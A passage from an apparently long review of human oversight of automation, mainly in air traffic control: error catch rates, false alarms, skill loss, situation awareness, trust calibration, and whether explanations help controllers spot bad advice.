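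Laboratory results may overstate or understate the danger for professionals. Students have less skill and less at stake, which would make them miss more errors. But the aid in Skitka's experiment failed 12 times in about 67 minutes, while a controller may work with a good system for months without meeting a serious failure and so gets far less practice at catching one. In real operations, colleagues may also notice the error, as a later section discusses.

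The experiments therefore give good reason to expect that trained people will sometimes miss errors they could have found unaided, but they do not provide a catch rate that an airport could apply to its own staff. Students caught 35% of errors, and assuming the same rate for controllers would be nearly as unjustified as assuming that they would catch every error because they are professionals.

### When fewer errors occur but each is likelier to pass

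If people check a machine less as it improves, a better machine could in principle be more dangerous. Whether it is depends on which changes faster, the machine's error rate or the share of errors that people catch:

errors that get through = recommendations × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose that 1% of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and people catch 60% of the wrong ones. Ten are wrong and four get through. Suppose that engineers then reduce the error rate to 0.1%, and that people who now rarely see an error catch only 20% of them:

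- earlier machine: 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.4 = 4
- improved machine: 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.8

Each error is now twice as likely to get past the reviewers, but the improved machine makes so few errors that only a fifth as many get through. Even if nobody checked its work, it would let through one error per 1,000 recommendations, fewer than the earlier machine did with its more attentive reviewers. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors cuts their number by a factor of 2.5, so if the machine's error rate falls by more than that, fewer errors get through even without a reviewer.

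This is a strong argument for improving the machine instead of asking people to try harder, but it leaves out differences in how harmful errors are. If the remaining errors are more than five times as harmful on average, total harm goes up. They might well be worse, because engineers find and correct common mistakes first. The remaining errors may occur in unusual situations that the data do not cover, like the diversions to Hanover, where many flights can run into the same problem at once.

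A more accurate system may also produce more recommendations. If it produces 5,000 in the time the old system took to produce 1,000, four errors still get through. An agency that reports only the error rate would record a tenfold improvement, even though staff and passengers would face as many uncaught errors as before.

The improvement also leaves reviewers with less useful work. At the new rates they stop only one bad recommendation in every 5,000, so to do more good than harm they must be much more selective about what they refuse.

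General suspicion of an aid does not help people pick out its mistakes. Woroch and colleagues describe a laboratory study by Wiegmann (2002) in which some participants agreed with an aid about as often as they had heard it was right, for example 80% of the time. If there are two possible answers and people choose at random which advice to reject, they are right in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases, compared with 80% if they always agree. Rejecting advice improves their accuracy only if more of the recommendations they reject are wrong than right.

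### Why a good alarm can usually be wrong

An alarm can spare people from having to keep looking for a danger, but when the danger is rare, most of its warnings can be false even if the alarm is accurate.

Suppose that one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, and that an alarm sounds in 95% of dangerous situations and in 5% of safe ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm is true is

(0.001 × 0.95) ÷ (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 1.9%

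If 100 of 100,000 situations are dangerous, and an alarm sounds in 95 of those and in 4,995 of the 99,900 safe ones, only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are true. A controller who investigated every alarm would find nothing wrong about 98% of the time.

The absence of an alarm is much better evidence. The alarm misses five dangers and correctly stays off in 94,905 safe situations, so only about one quiet situation in 19,000 is dangerous. A controller who works with this alarm for a year will learn that it is usually wrong when it sounds and almost always right when it does not. Both lessons are accurate, but together they could make the controller slow to respond to an alarm and stop looking for danger when the alarm is silent.

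An engineer can make false alarms rarer by requiring stronger evidence before the alarm sounds. If this reduced false alarms from 5% to 0.5% of safe situations and detection from 95% to 80% of dangerous ones, about 14% of alarms would be true instead of 1.9%. But the alarm would miss 20 of the 100 dangers in every 100,000 situations instead of five. Only better sensors or a better model can reduce both kinds of error.

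People who have investigated many false alarms begin to respond to alerts slowly or not at all. Researchers call this loss of compliance the "cry wolf" effect. Misses reduce reliance on the system, so a controller who knows that an alert sometimes fails to sound keeps checking the radar when everything is quiet, which takes attention from other work. In Rovira and Parasuraman's experiment, controllers did slightly worse with an aid that missed conflicts than with one that gave false alarms, but the difference was marginal.

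Training can also encourage controllers to rely on an alerting tool more than they should. Humm and Abate write that when one conflict-detection tool shows no warnings, "the controller can be assured that no potential conflicts exist at that time". Elsewhere they say the tool may discover "most" short-term conflicts. A controller taught only the first statement would have no reason to look for conflicts the tool misses.

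A single accuracy figure does not show any of this. The alarm in the example is right in 95% of situations, although 98% of its alarms are false. A device that never sounded would be right in 99.9% of situations but useless, because it would detect nothing.

*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) combined 12 studies and estimated that an automated aid begins to improve people's performance when it is right about 65% of the time. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. The figures from Skitka's experiment imply a higher threshold of about 80%, but they come from one experiment with one kind of task.

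The researchers then applied their threshold to Conflict Probe, FAA software that predicts conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. The software scored above the threshold's confidence interval when they counted a large number of safe pairs of aircraft that it had correctly ignored, and below the interval when they left those pairs out. Rein and colleagues suggest also looking at the share of alerts that are true, known as the positive predictive value, which is closer to what a controller experiences. But the studies did not show how high that share has to be.

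### Do controllers stop listening to alarms?

Measurements from working control centres confirm that false alarms are common. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* that 62% of conflict alerts in US en-route centres were nuisances, as were 91% of their low-altitude warnings. In the facilities that handle traffic around airports, 44% of conflict alerts were nuisances. The researchers judged alerts partly by whether and when controllers responded, so these figures probably include correct alerts about conflicts that a controller was already handling.

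If the cry-wolf effect were strong, controllers in such centres should respond slowly to true alerts or ignore some of them. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for this in recorded tracks of real aircraft around 495 conflict alerts. They worked out which alerts were true and checked whether and when an aircraft changed its path. They found that 45% of the alerts were false, with rates from 28% to 58%. The conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, covers five facilities and has slightly different totals, with 497 alerts, 47% of them false.

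These rates are much lower than the 98% in the worked example because most pairs of aircraft in a sector are far apart, and a well-designed program wouldn't warn about them. With the example's danger and detection rates, 45% of alarms would be false if the alarm sounded in about 0.08% of safe situations instead of 5%.

Wickens and colleagues found little sign of a cry-wolf effect. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true, and these controllers did not respond more slowly. Ignoring a false alert is the right response. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded. They were following the traffic themselves and using the alert as a backup, so false alerts had less chance to mislead them.

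This is better evidence about professionals than any of the laboratory experiments, because the controllers were doing their normal work with real aircraft. But a comparison of five facilities can miss a fairly strong relationship, since a correlation across five points must reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The controllers were also still separating the aircraft themselves. If software took over most of that work, they might no longer see conflicts before the alert did, and the alert would become their main source of information instead of a backup.

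When a conflict was difficult to visualise, and controllers most needed an alert, they were more likely to wait for one but less likely to act on it when it came. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the alert did not need substantial changes, but that designers might modify it to help with these conflicts.

The alert also has to attract attention. Humm and Abate report that busy controllers can overlook the small flashing red label used in some systems, and at Überlingen nobody in the control room noticed the audible alert. In the records, an unnoticed alert can look like a cry-wolf effect, in which controllers dismiss an alert because earlier ones were false. Unnoticed alerts need to be more noticeable, while dismissed alerts need to be right more often.

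Some controllers work with much less reliable alerts than those in the American centres. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 short-term conflict alerts from a system in West African upper airspace over 11 months. Controllers received about one alert a day, and experts classified all but two of the 315 (99.4%) as false. The findings of Wickens and colleagues do not show how people respond at that rate, because none of the centres they studied had more than 58% false alerts.

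The West African system has more than 11 kinds of alarm, and its controllers use several others to anticipate conflicts. According to the full paper, if false conflict alerts sound the same as other alarms, controllers may begin to disregard those as well. They could then fail to respond to a warning that an aircraft is too close to the ground because a different part of the system has given false alerts nearly every day.

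## Do awareness and skill survive when the machine does the deciding?

If software takes over separating aircraft, controllers may stop following the traffic closely enough to step in, and after some years they may lose the skill to do so. Bainbridge described both dangers in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants with some examples from cockpits.

### Bainbridge's argument

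Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, began by describing designers who think operators are unreliable and try to remove them. They automate the tasks they can specify and leave people the rest, along with monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. At an airport, software might sequence departures on ordinary days and hand the task to a controller when snow closes a runway and half the target times are wrong.

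Someone who takes over a process needs practice at controlling it. An experienced operator moves the process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. Physical skills deteriorate with disuse, so an expert who has only watched the process for years may perform like a novice. They also can't easily tell whether a swing comes from a fault in the process or from their own clumsy correction.

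Knowledge of the process fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often. They learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience.

The operator also needs a current picture of the process, including readings, predictions and plans, and this takes time to build. Some operators of manual plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. If a tower controller needed 10 seconds to learn where each aircraft was and what it would do next, 15 aircraft would take two and a half minutes, but the controller in the runway conflict described earlier had 50 seconds.

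People usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than normal when they have had the least practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

People cannot reliably monitor a machine that makes the decisions. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them log the readings does not guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installs a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the person monitoring it can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

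The paper relies mostly on reasoning and reports few measurements, so it predicts that automation will weaken people's ability to take over but doesn't estimate how much or how soon.

### How an operator falls out of the loop

In lecture slides on the out-of-the-loop problem, Endsley distinguishes loss of skill from loss of situation awareness, which she links to poorer monitoring, changed feedback and passive processing. The last two can affect even an operator who is looking at the right screen.

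Automation changes the feedback operators receive. Bainbridge noted that automatic control can hide a developing fault by correcting for its effects until it no longer can. For example, if a taxiway gradually became slower, a departure manager could lengthen the expected taxi times and move the start-up times, so the sequence would still look orderly. A controller working by hand would notice aircraft reaching the runway late and ask why.

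People process information more passively when they read a result instead of working it out. A controller who decides which of two aircraft goes first has to compare their positions and taxi times, and remembers some of this afterwards. A controller who sees only the finished order may know that one aircraft is third but not what would happen if it were late.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach decisions. People took longer to decide after the expert system failed, and this delay was associated with low awareness. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. The researchers thought passive processing was the most likely cause.

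### More automation and worse failures

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and correlated this ranking with the ranking of the results. The correlation ranges from −1, where more automation always went with a lower score, to +1, where it always went with a higher one.

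| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

Ignoring ties, +0.51 means the more automated of two conditions did better in about three out of four comparisons, and −0.34 means it did worse in about two out of three. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

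The pattern was stronger in six experiments comparing automation that only helps people analyse a situation with automation that also selects an action. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is weak support for the view that machines should help people reason without recommending an answer.

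The method also discards the size of each effect. A condition that was slightly worse and one that was much worse get the same rank, and differences that were not statistically significant count as ties. An airport cannot use these correlations to work out how many extra minutes a controller would need to recover.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis. Of the other four, one gave military personnel a task outside their expertise, and only one, Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment with controllers, measured performance after a breakdown. That experiment was scored as showing no effect on any outcome, although the controllers had detected one conflict better with no aid than with an inaccurate one. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that levels of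 automation are a useful guide for designers. They cite an FAA report on several airlines that had based their policies on a fixed hierarchy of levels but gave it up because pilots switch the autopilot, autothrottle and other functions on and off in different combinations.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in which licensed nuclear crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator. The crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and they handled failures no worse.

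Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied that the study had tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the simulated plant stuck, but the software that guided crews through the procedures kept working, and a working aid could well help people deal with a faulty valve. The awareness measure covered which readings mattered, not their current values, so a crew could score well without knowing whether the valve was open. Each condition had only eight crews, and the operators' own ratings suggested that they felt further out of the loop with more automation.

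The reply is convincing about what the experiment failed to test, but it does not provide the missing evidence from professionals. Wickens and colleagues themselves call the question open for complex workplaces. The dispute also points to two situations an airport should plan for. More automation may help the controller when a runway closes and the sequencing software still works, but the laboratory evidence suggests it will make recovery harder when the software itself fails or gives bad times.

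### When an aid raises awareness

Automation can also improve awareness by freeing people's attention. Bainbridge described an experiment in which pilots dealing with an emergency in the aircraft reported more planning with the autopilot on, presumably because they did not have to fly by hand. When the difficulty came from conditions outside the aircraft, they reported planning in less depth, perhaps because the autopilot was dealing with those conditions for them.

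In the meta-analysis, awareness fell with more automation in five of the 11 experiments that measured it, did not change in four and rose in two. One of those two was *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), in which 30 people did a demanding control task. Endsley has therefore produced some of the best-known evidence on each side.

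Awareness seems to depend a great deal on how people use the attention that automation frees. A review of driving studies, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), concluded that awareness falls below that of manual driving if drivers take up other tasks. A highly automated car gives them more opportunity for this than cruise control, which still requires them to watch the road. A controller whose software orders the departures could use the time to watch the taxiways, which would improve awareness, or management could give that controller a second position. The number of staff on duty may therefore affect awareness as much as the software does.

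### Which flying skills pilots kept

A good briefing can restore lost awareness within minutes, but it can't restore a lost skill. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of 17,844 flying hours, in a full simulator. The pilots flew with the autopilot, then by hand with a display that showed them which way to steer, and then by hand without that display. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised flying by hand without the display.

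The 16 pilots did fairly well. On arrivals, they strayed more than 300 feet from one of 48 assigned altitudes with the autopilot on, and from five of 48 in each of the hand-flown conditions. The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest decline. Pilots had more trouble when breaking off a landing, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots in one of the hand-flown conditions.

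The pilots had more trouble with thinking tasks. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which stores the route and tracks the aircraft along it, and asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacons. All had learned this in early training, but none still practised it. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, so they remembered how to use the equipment. But they missed five of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet, while their altitude errors in hand-flown arrivals averaged less than 1,000 feet. Controllers commonly keep aircraft only 1,000 feet apart vertically. The pilots also struggled to recognise instrument failures after the researchers had secretly disabled the warnings.

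About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without the steering display. How often their minds wandered during automated flight was associated with their performance on the thinking tasks, but not with their hand-flying errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their cognitive skills if they actively follow the automation. The association cannot establish this, because pilots who are weak at navigation may also find it harder to stay interested.

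The test also made things harder than a normal flight, because the copilot was working for the experimenters and did not point out mistakes.

Other research is less reassuring about hand-flying. Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an instrument approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their precision significantly better than total experience or time since flight school. This is compatible with the result from Casner's team, which counted only large deviations. Pilots can lose precision well before they miss an altitude by 300 feet. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, found that 30 airline pilots flew basic instrument manoeuvres below the standard for an airline licence. But the study had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so it cannot show how much of this was due to automation.

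Controllers' work is closer to the navigation task than to hand-flying. Controllers need to remember a plan, predict where aircraft will be and notice when something does not fit. These are the skills the 747 pilots seemed to have lost most.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The most discussed recent evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark possible polyps on the doctor's screen during the examination. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, they used the AI on some days and not on others.

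The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to the system. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

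The fall of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Detection of advanced adenomas hardly changed, at 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after. Two of the authors told GI & Hepatology News that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior".

But Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the same time, on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Doctors may have been more rushed or tired, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Patients in the second period were also slightly younger. The researchers adjusted for age, but in their main analysis they only split patients into two groups, under 60 and 60 or over.

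The results on the days with AI strengthen this objection. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it before the change. In an earlier trial, the same device raised detection by about a fifth. If it did so here, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 21% of those patients without it, close to the 22.4% they found on days without AI. Leaving aside the device's contribution, detection therefore seems to have dropped by a similar amount on both kinds of day. A change in patients or workload would produce this pattern, but so would doctors becoming less attentive in general.

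The study did not include similar centres that had not introduced AI, a comparison that could have helped to separate these explanations. Budzyń and colleagues discuss most of these weaknesses and call for randomised crossover trials. Even if AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in three months. They may have searched less carefully on days without AI because they had got used to its help, and that habit should be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

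### Keeping people able to take over

Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". The proposed remedies are sensible, but most have little direct evidence.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift. The *Flying the Needles* results fit this advice, but they compare pilots who already had different amounts of practice, so they do not show what happens when an airline gives its pilots more. The Polish doctors did 47% of their examinations without AI in the second period, far more unaided practice than any airline or airport is likely to offer. If AI caused the fall in detection, that practice did not prevent it.

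Permission to practise flying by hand may not be enough either. According to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), pilots avoid it because they fear the airline's data monitoring will flag their deviations. An airline that wants them to practise has to tolerate somewhat less precise flying while they do.

Regulators can make practice compulsory. In Britain, controllers have to work a minimum number of hours each month to stay qualified for a position. This works well as long as they spend those hours controlling. If the minimum were 20 hours and software made 95% of the decisions, a controller could meet the requirement with about one hour's worth of decisions a month, and most of those might be easy. The rule would then have to count the time controllers spend deciding for themselves, or the number of conflicts they resolve.

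Rotating staff is another way to give them practice. Haslbeck and Hörmann propose moving long-haul pilots to short-haul flights more often, or having them fly both, because long-haul crews make few landings. An airport could move controllers between automated and manual positions, but only while it still has manual ones. Maastricht's plan to automate basic traffic, for example at night, would leave controllers plenty of practice with complex traffic, but it would remove the quiet periods when trainees and controllers returning from leave can practise at lower risk.

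Some engineers want the automation itself to hand tasks back to people. In Ballas (1992), the computer takes over one task when another becomes difficult, and the pilot resumes it when the difficulty passes. This gives people regular practice, but at each handover they must work out the state of the task again. Bainbridge cites evidence that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling, even when they choose the moment themselves. An airport should therefore schedule handovers for quiet periods and never let the software return a task because the situation has become too hard for the software to handle.

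Simulators let people practise handling failures without endangering anyone. Making the real system fail on purpose would keep operators alert, but Bainbridge warned that they would stop trusting it. Instructors can rehearse only the faults they have thought of, so Bainbridge argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies instead of specific responses. People in a simulator also expect something to go wrong, so a session is a better test of whether they can recover from a failure than of whether they would notice one. In the opinion of most participants in Halldale's survey, who do the training, simulator training alone is insufficient.

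Designers can also leave part of the thinking to people during normal work. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, asked online volunteers to decide whether a Mars probe should land. Those who first assessed the weather, satellite positions and entry angle made better judgements and were better at recognising when the AI was wrong. However, the comparison group never saw this information, so the benefit may have come from having it rather than from assessing it first. The volunteers also had unlimited time.

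An airport could test the effects of hands-on practice while adding little delay to flights. If sequencing by hand adds a minute to each departure and the runway handles 35 departures an hour, one hour of practice a week adds a total of 35 minutes of delay. Managers could randomly assign half the controllers to this practice, then give everyone the same unannounced software failure in a simulator six months later.

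## Do explanations bring trust into line with reliability?

Controllers don't have time to check every recommendation, so even those who can still spot a bad departure order need a sense of when the software is likely to be wrong. Many engineers hope to provide this by having the software explain its recommendations. If a sequencing tool shows that it put a flight third because of a forecast that baggage loading will finish late, someone who knows that loading has already finished can discount the result.

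### Trust that follows reliability

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on trust between people and trust in machines. It describes problems caused by both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty kept trusting its navigation system after it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit of automation.

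Their account includes resolution and specificity as well as calibration. Resolution is how finely people's trust varies with the system's capability. Specificity is whether people trust the right component (functional specificity) and adjust their trust from moment to moment as the system's capability changes (temporal specificity).

Suppose a sequencing tool is right 98% of the time in clear weather and 80% of the time in thunderstorms, and makes 900 of every 1,000 recommendations in clear weather. It is right 96.2% of the time overall. A user who trusts that average has an accurate belief about the tool as a whole, but expects its errors in the wrong places:

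| | Clear weather | Thunderstorms |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 900 | 100 |
| Actual errors | 18 | 20 |
| Errors the user expects | 34 | 4 |

Suppose the user has time to check 100 recommendations and spots every error in them. Spreading the checks evenly finds about four errors, while checking only storm recommendations finds 20. Both take 400 minutes at four minutes per check, so a user whose trust better matches the system's reliability can catch five times as many errors in the same time.

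A user who knows that storms are a problem but lowers their trust only from 97% to 95% has poor resolution. Functional specificity, which means setting trust separately for each of the tool's functions, would help further. If all the storm errors came from predicted off-block times and the taxi times stayed accurate, the user could still accept the taxi times unchanged.

Lee and See describe three kinds of information on which people base trust: how well the system has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it for. Trust that depends on only one of these tends to be fragile. For example, someone who has only seen a tool predict turnarounds well through a dry spring has no warning that it will struggle in July, when lightning stops work on the ramp. They could work this out if they knew that the tool bases its predictions on past turnarounds. The best argument for explanations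 is that they could let people anticipate failures they have never seen.

People inclined to trust machines do not necessarily monitor them worse. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See discuss, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of an automated system's failures in one condition, while low scorers detected 18.7%. One possible reason is that trusting people adjust better to what a system can do, though Lee and See say this needs more research.

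### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Controllers also turn down advice that would work. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, tested whether they do so because software solves problems differently from how they would. Sixteen controllers from the Shannon control centre in Ireland, three of them trainees, first resolved conflicts between simulated aircraft by hand. About three weeks later they worked the same traffic again, with the map rotated and the waypoints renamed so they would not recognise it. This time, what looked like an automated aid proposed a solution to each conflict, but it was replaying either the controller's own earlier solution or a colleague's different but workable one.

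Controllers accepted 75% of the 256 replays of their own solutions and 57% of their colleagues' solutions. They also responded about a second faster to their own. They said afterwards that they had not recognised the 64 of their own that they rejected.

This is weaker evidence of distrust than it appears. The researchers had told the controllers that the advice would always resolve the conflict but might not be the best way to do it, and encouraged them to find solutions they preferred. Rejecting workable advice was therefore reasonable, and it took a few seconds and some effort but did not reduce safety. The study also had no comparison with advice that controllers believed came from a colleague.

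In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015) examined three possible reasons for this with 14 Swedish controllers. People might solve the same conflict differently on different occasions, they might dislike advice from machines, or the display might make the advice hard to understand.

The most plausible explanation is that the controllers were inconsistent. Each controller solved the same conflict four times. Ten were consistent by at least one of the researchers' definitions, for example by always sending the aircraft they turned behind the other one. But only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. A replay could therefore match a controller's general approach and still differ from what that controller would choose when they saw it.

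The other two possibilities remain open. One test with five experienced controllers examined whether it mattered if advice came from a person or a machine, but they accepted 19 of 20 recommendations, so a difference could hardly have shown up. Some admitted accepting advice they disagreed with. Nine trainees compared two displays and found the more detailed one easier to understand, but the extra detail did not change how often they accepted advice.

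An airport should therefore be careful about inferring trust from acceptance rates. People in these studies rejected their own solutions and accepted advice they thought was wrong. The Shannon controllers also accepted 75% of the advice in heavy traffic but only 57% in light traffic, although the advice was workable in both. Westin suggests that time pressure may have kept them from evaluating it fully. If so, their acceptance depended partly on workload and would have been just as high if some of the advice had been bad.

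Matching a tool to a person's style also raises acceptance without improving the advice, and Westin warns that personalised systems can influence trust regardless of their reliability. A tool that imitates a controller repeats that controller's mistakes, so it can't provide a useful second opinion. It may make handovers harder too, because the next controller has to understand a plan shaped by someone else's habits.

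Westin and colleagues suggest starting with advice that matches the controller's style and moving away from it as trust develops, so that the tool can eventually teach better solutions. This might help a good system gain acceptance in its first months. But the controller would have formed that trust by seeing familiar solutions, which give little evidence of how reliable the later, unfamiliar ones are.

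### Two European tests of explanations

The European project MAHALO tested personalised advice and explanations together. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues, 2022) reports results from 32 of the 34 controllers recruited in Italy and Sweden. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Some weeks later, they supervised an AI agent that handled routine traffic and proposed a new heading for one aircraft in each conflict. The proposal was based on the controller's own habits, the group's habits, or an optimiser that used neither.

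The researchers also varied how much the screen showed. The simplest version showed only the proposed heading. Another added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, and the fullest also included text explaining how far apart the aircraft would pass.

Showing controllers more information had no significant overall effect on their responses, though these tended to be worse. Personalisation had mixed effects. In one Swedish scenario, controllers agreed more with the personal and group advice than with the optimiser's, while in one Italian scenario they agreed most with the optimiser's. The researchers had too little data to train a stable model of each controller, so they built the personal advice from patterns they found in that person's solutions, and the study did not fully test machine learning.

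Controllers seemed to care most about the distance between the aircraft. The Italian optimiser aimed for about seven nautical miles and the Swedish one for more than ten. When the screen showed more information, controllers who normally left a distance similar to the optimiser's tended to respond as well or better, and the others tended to respond worse. In one Italian scenario with the fullest display, the typical controller with a similar usual distance left the distance unchanged, while the typical controller among the others changed it by 2.6 miles.

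This pattern is suggestive but not firm. The researchers compared the two groups on seven measures, with three displays and four sets of scenarios. About four of these 84 comparisons would be significant by chance alone. The researchers report 11, but some of those measure nearly the same thing.

If the pattern is real, the explanations succeeded in helping controllers see that they disagreed with the advice. Westin and colleagues argue that explanations should help people make an informed decision, even if they accept less advice as a result. But the controllers' disagreements were about preferences, and the experiment did not vary how often the advice was wrong, so it can't show whether explanations help people catch errors.

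Another European project, ARTIMATION, compared three ways of presenting an algorithm's solution to a conflict. Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested them with 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training (*Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, 2024). A plain display showed the new routes, the instructions to give and how close the aircraft would come to each other. A heat map added coloured areas showing which other routes would be safe or unsafe. A storyboard showed the solution step by step, along with alternatives and what to do if the controller waited.

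All 11 experts preferred the plain display, mainly because it was easy to understand and let them decide faster. Six students also preferred it for future use, while three chose the heat map and one the storyboard. Participants' trust did not differ significantly between displays. For difficult conflicts, participants rated their understanding of why the algorithm had produced its solution at an average of 3.44 out of 5 with every display, so the added material did not make them feel they understood the reasons better.

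The experts may have preferred the plain display simply because it resembled their existing tools and they had little training with the others. In measurements of brain activity, they appeared to react more favourably to the storyboard, but the difference was not significant. Participants saw more use for the detailed displays in training and planning, when they would have time to study them. During the experiment they had between 30 and 60 seconds to look at each solution, which would take up most or all of the time available in a runway conflict.

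Official accounts of these projects are more favourable. CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, reports that ARTIMATION demonstrated "operational feasibility and partial trust". Its article on TAPAS, a similar project that tested explanations with controllers for a week, quotes a project member describing "impressive user acceptance". High acceptance would be a good result only if people could still reject bad advice.

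### When explanations make wrong advice convincing

An explanation improves calibration if it leads people to accept more right recommendations and fewer wrong ones. Suppose that in thunderstorms, when the tool is right 80% of the time, people accept 80% of its right recommendations and 65% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 90% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 recommendations, they now accept eight more right ones and three more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong recommendation does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the explanations do net harm, even though people may feel better informed.

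In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answers, whether or not they were correct, and did not improve the combined performance of person and machine. The effect may differ for controllers, because an explanation of a route is easier to check against a radar screen than one about a book review, but a busy controller has less time to check it.

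An explanation usually draws on the same data as the recommendation. In the late-departure example, the tool could explain its time of 10:15 by showing that the loader had stopped. A handler who knows that the crew has fixed the loader would see the mistake immediately. The tower controller, who does not know this, would see a sensible reason for the wrong time and might trust that time more. The same explanation can therefore improve or worsen a person's calibration, depending on whether that person has information the software lacks.

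Engineers sometimes limit explanations for this reason. In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) argue for a balance in how much a system explains, because too much explanation can cause overtrust or distract the pilot. Their model is the F-16's automatic ground avoidance system, whose response is simple enough for pilots to learn beforehand.

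Language models make the problem harder because they can produce a fluent explanation for almost any answer. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of the models' answers. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Today's models are much better than those in the study, but a lower error rate does not by itself make wrong explanations easier to recognise.

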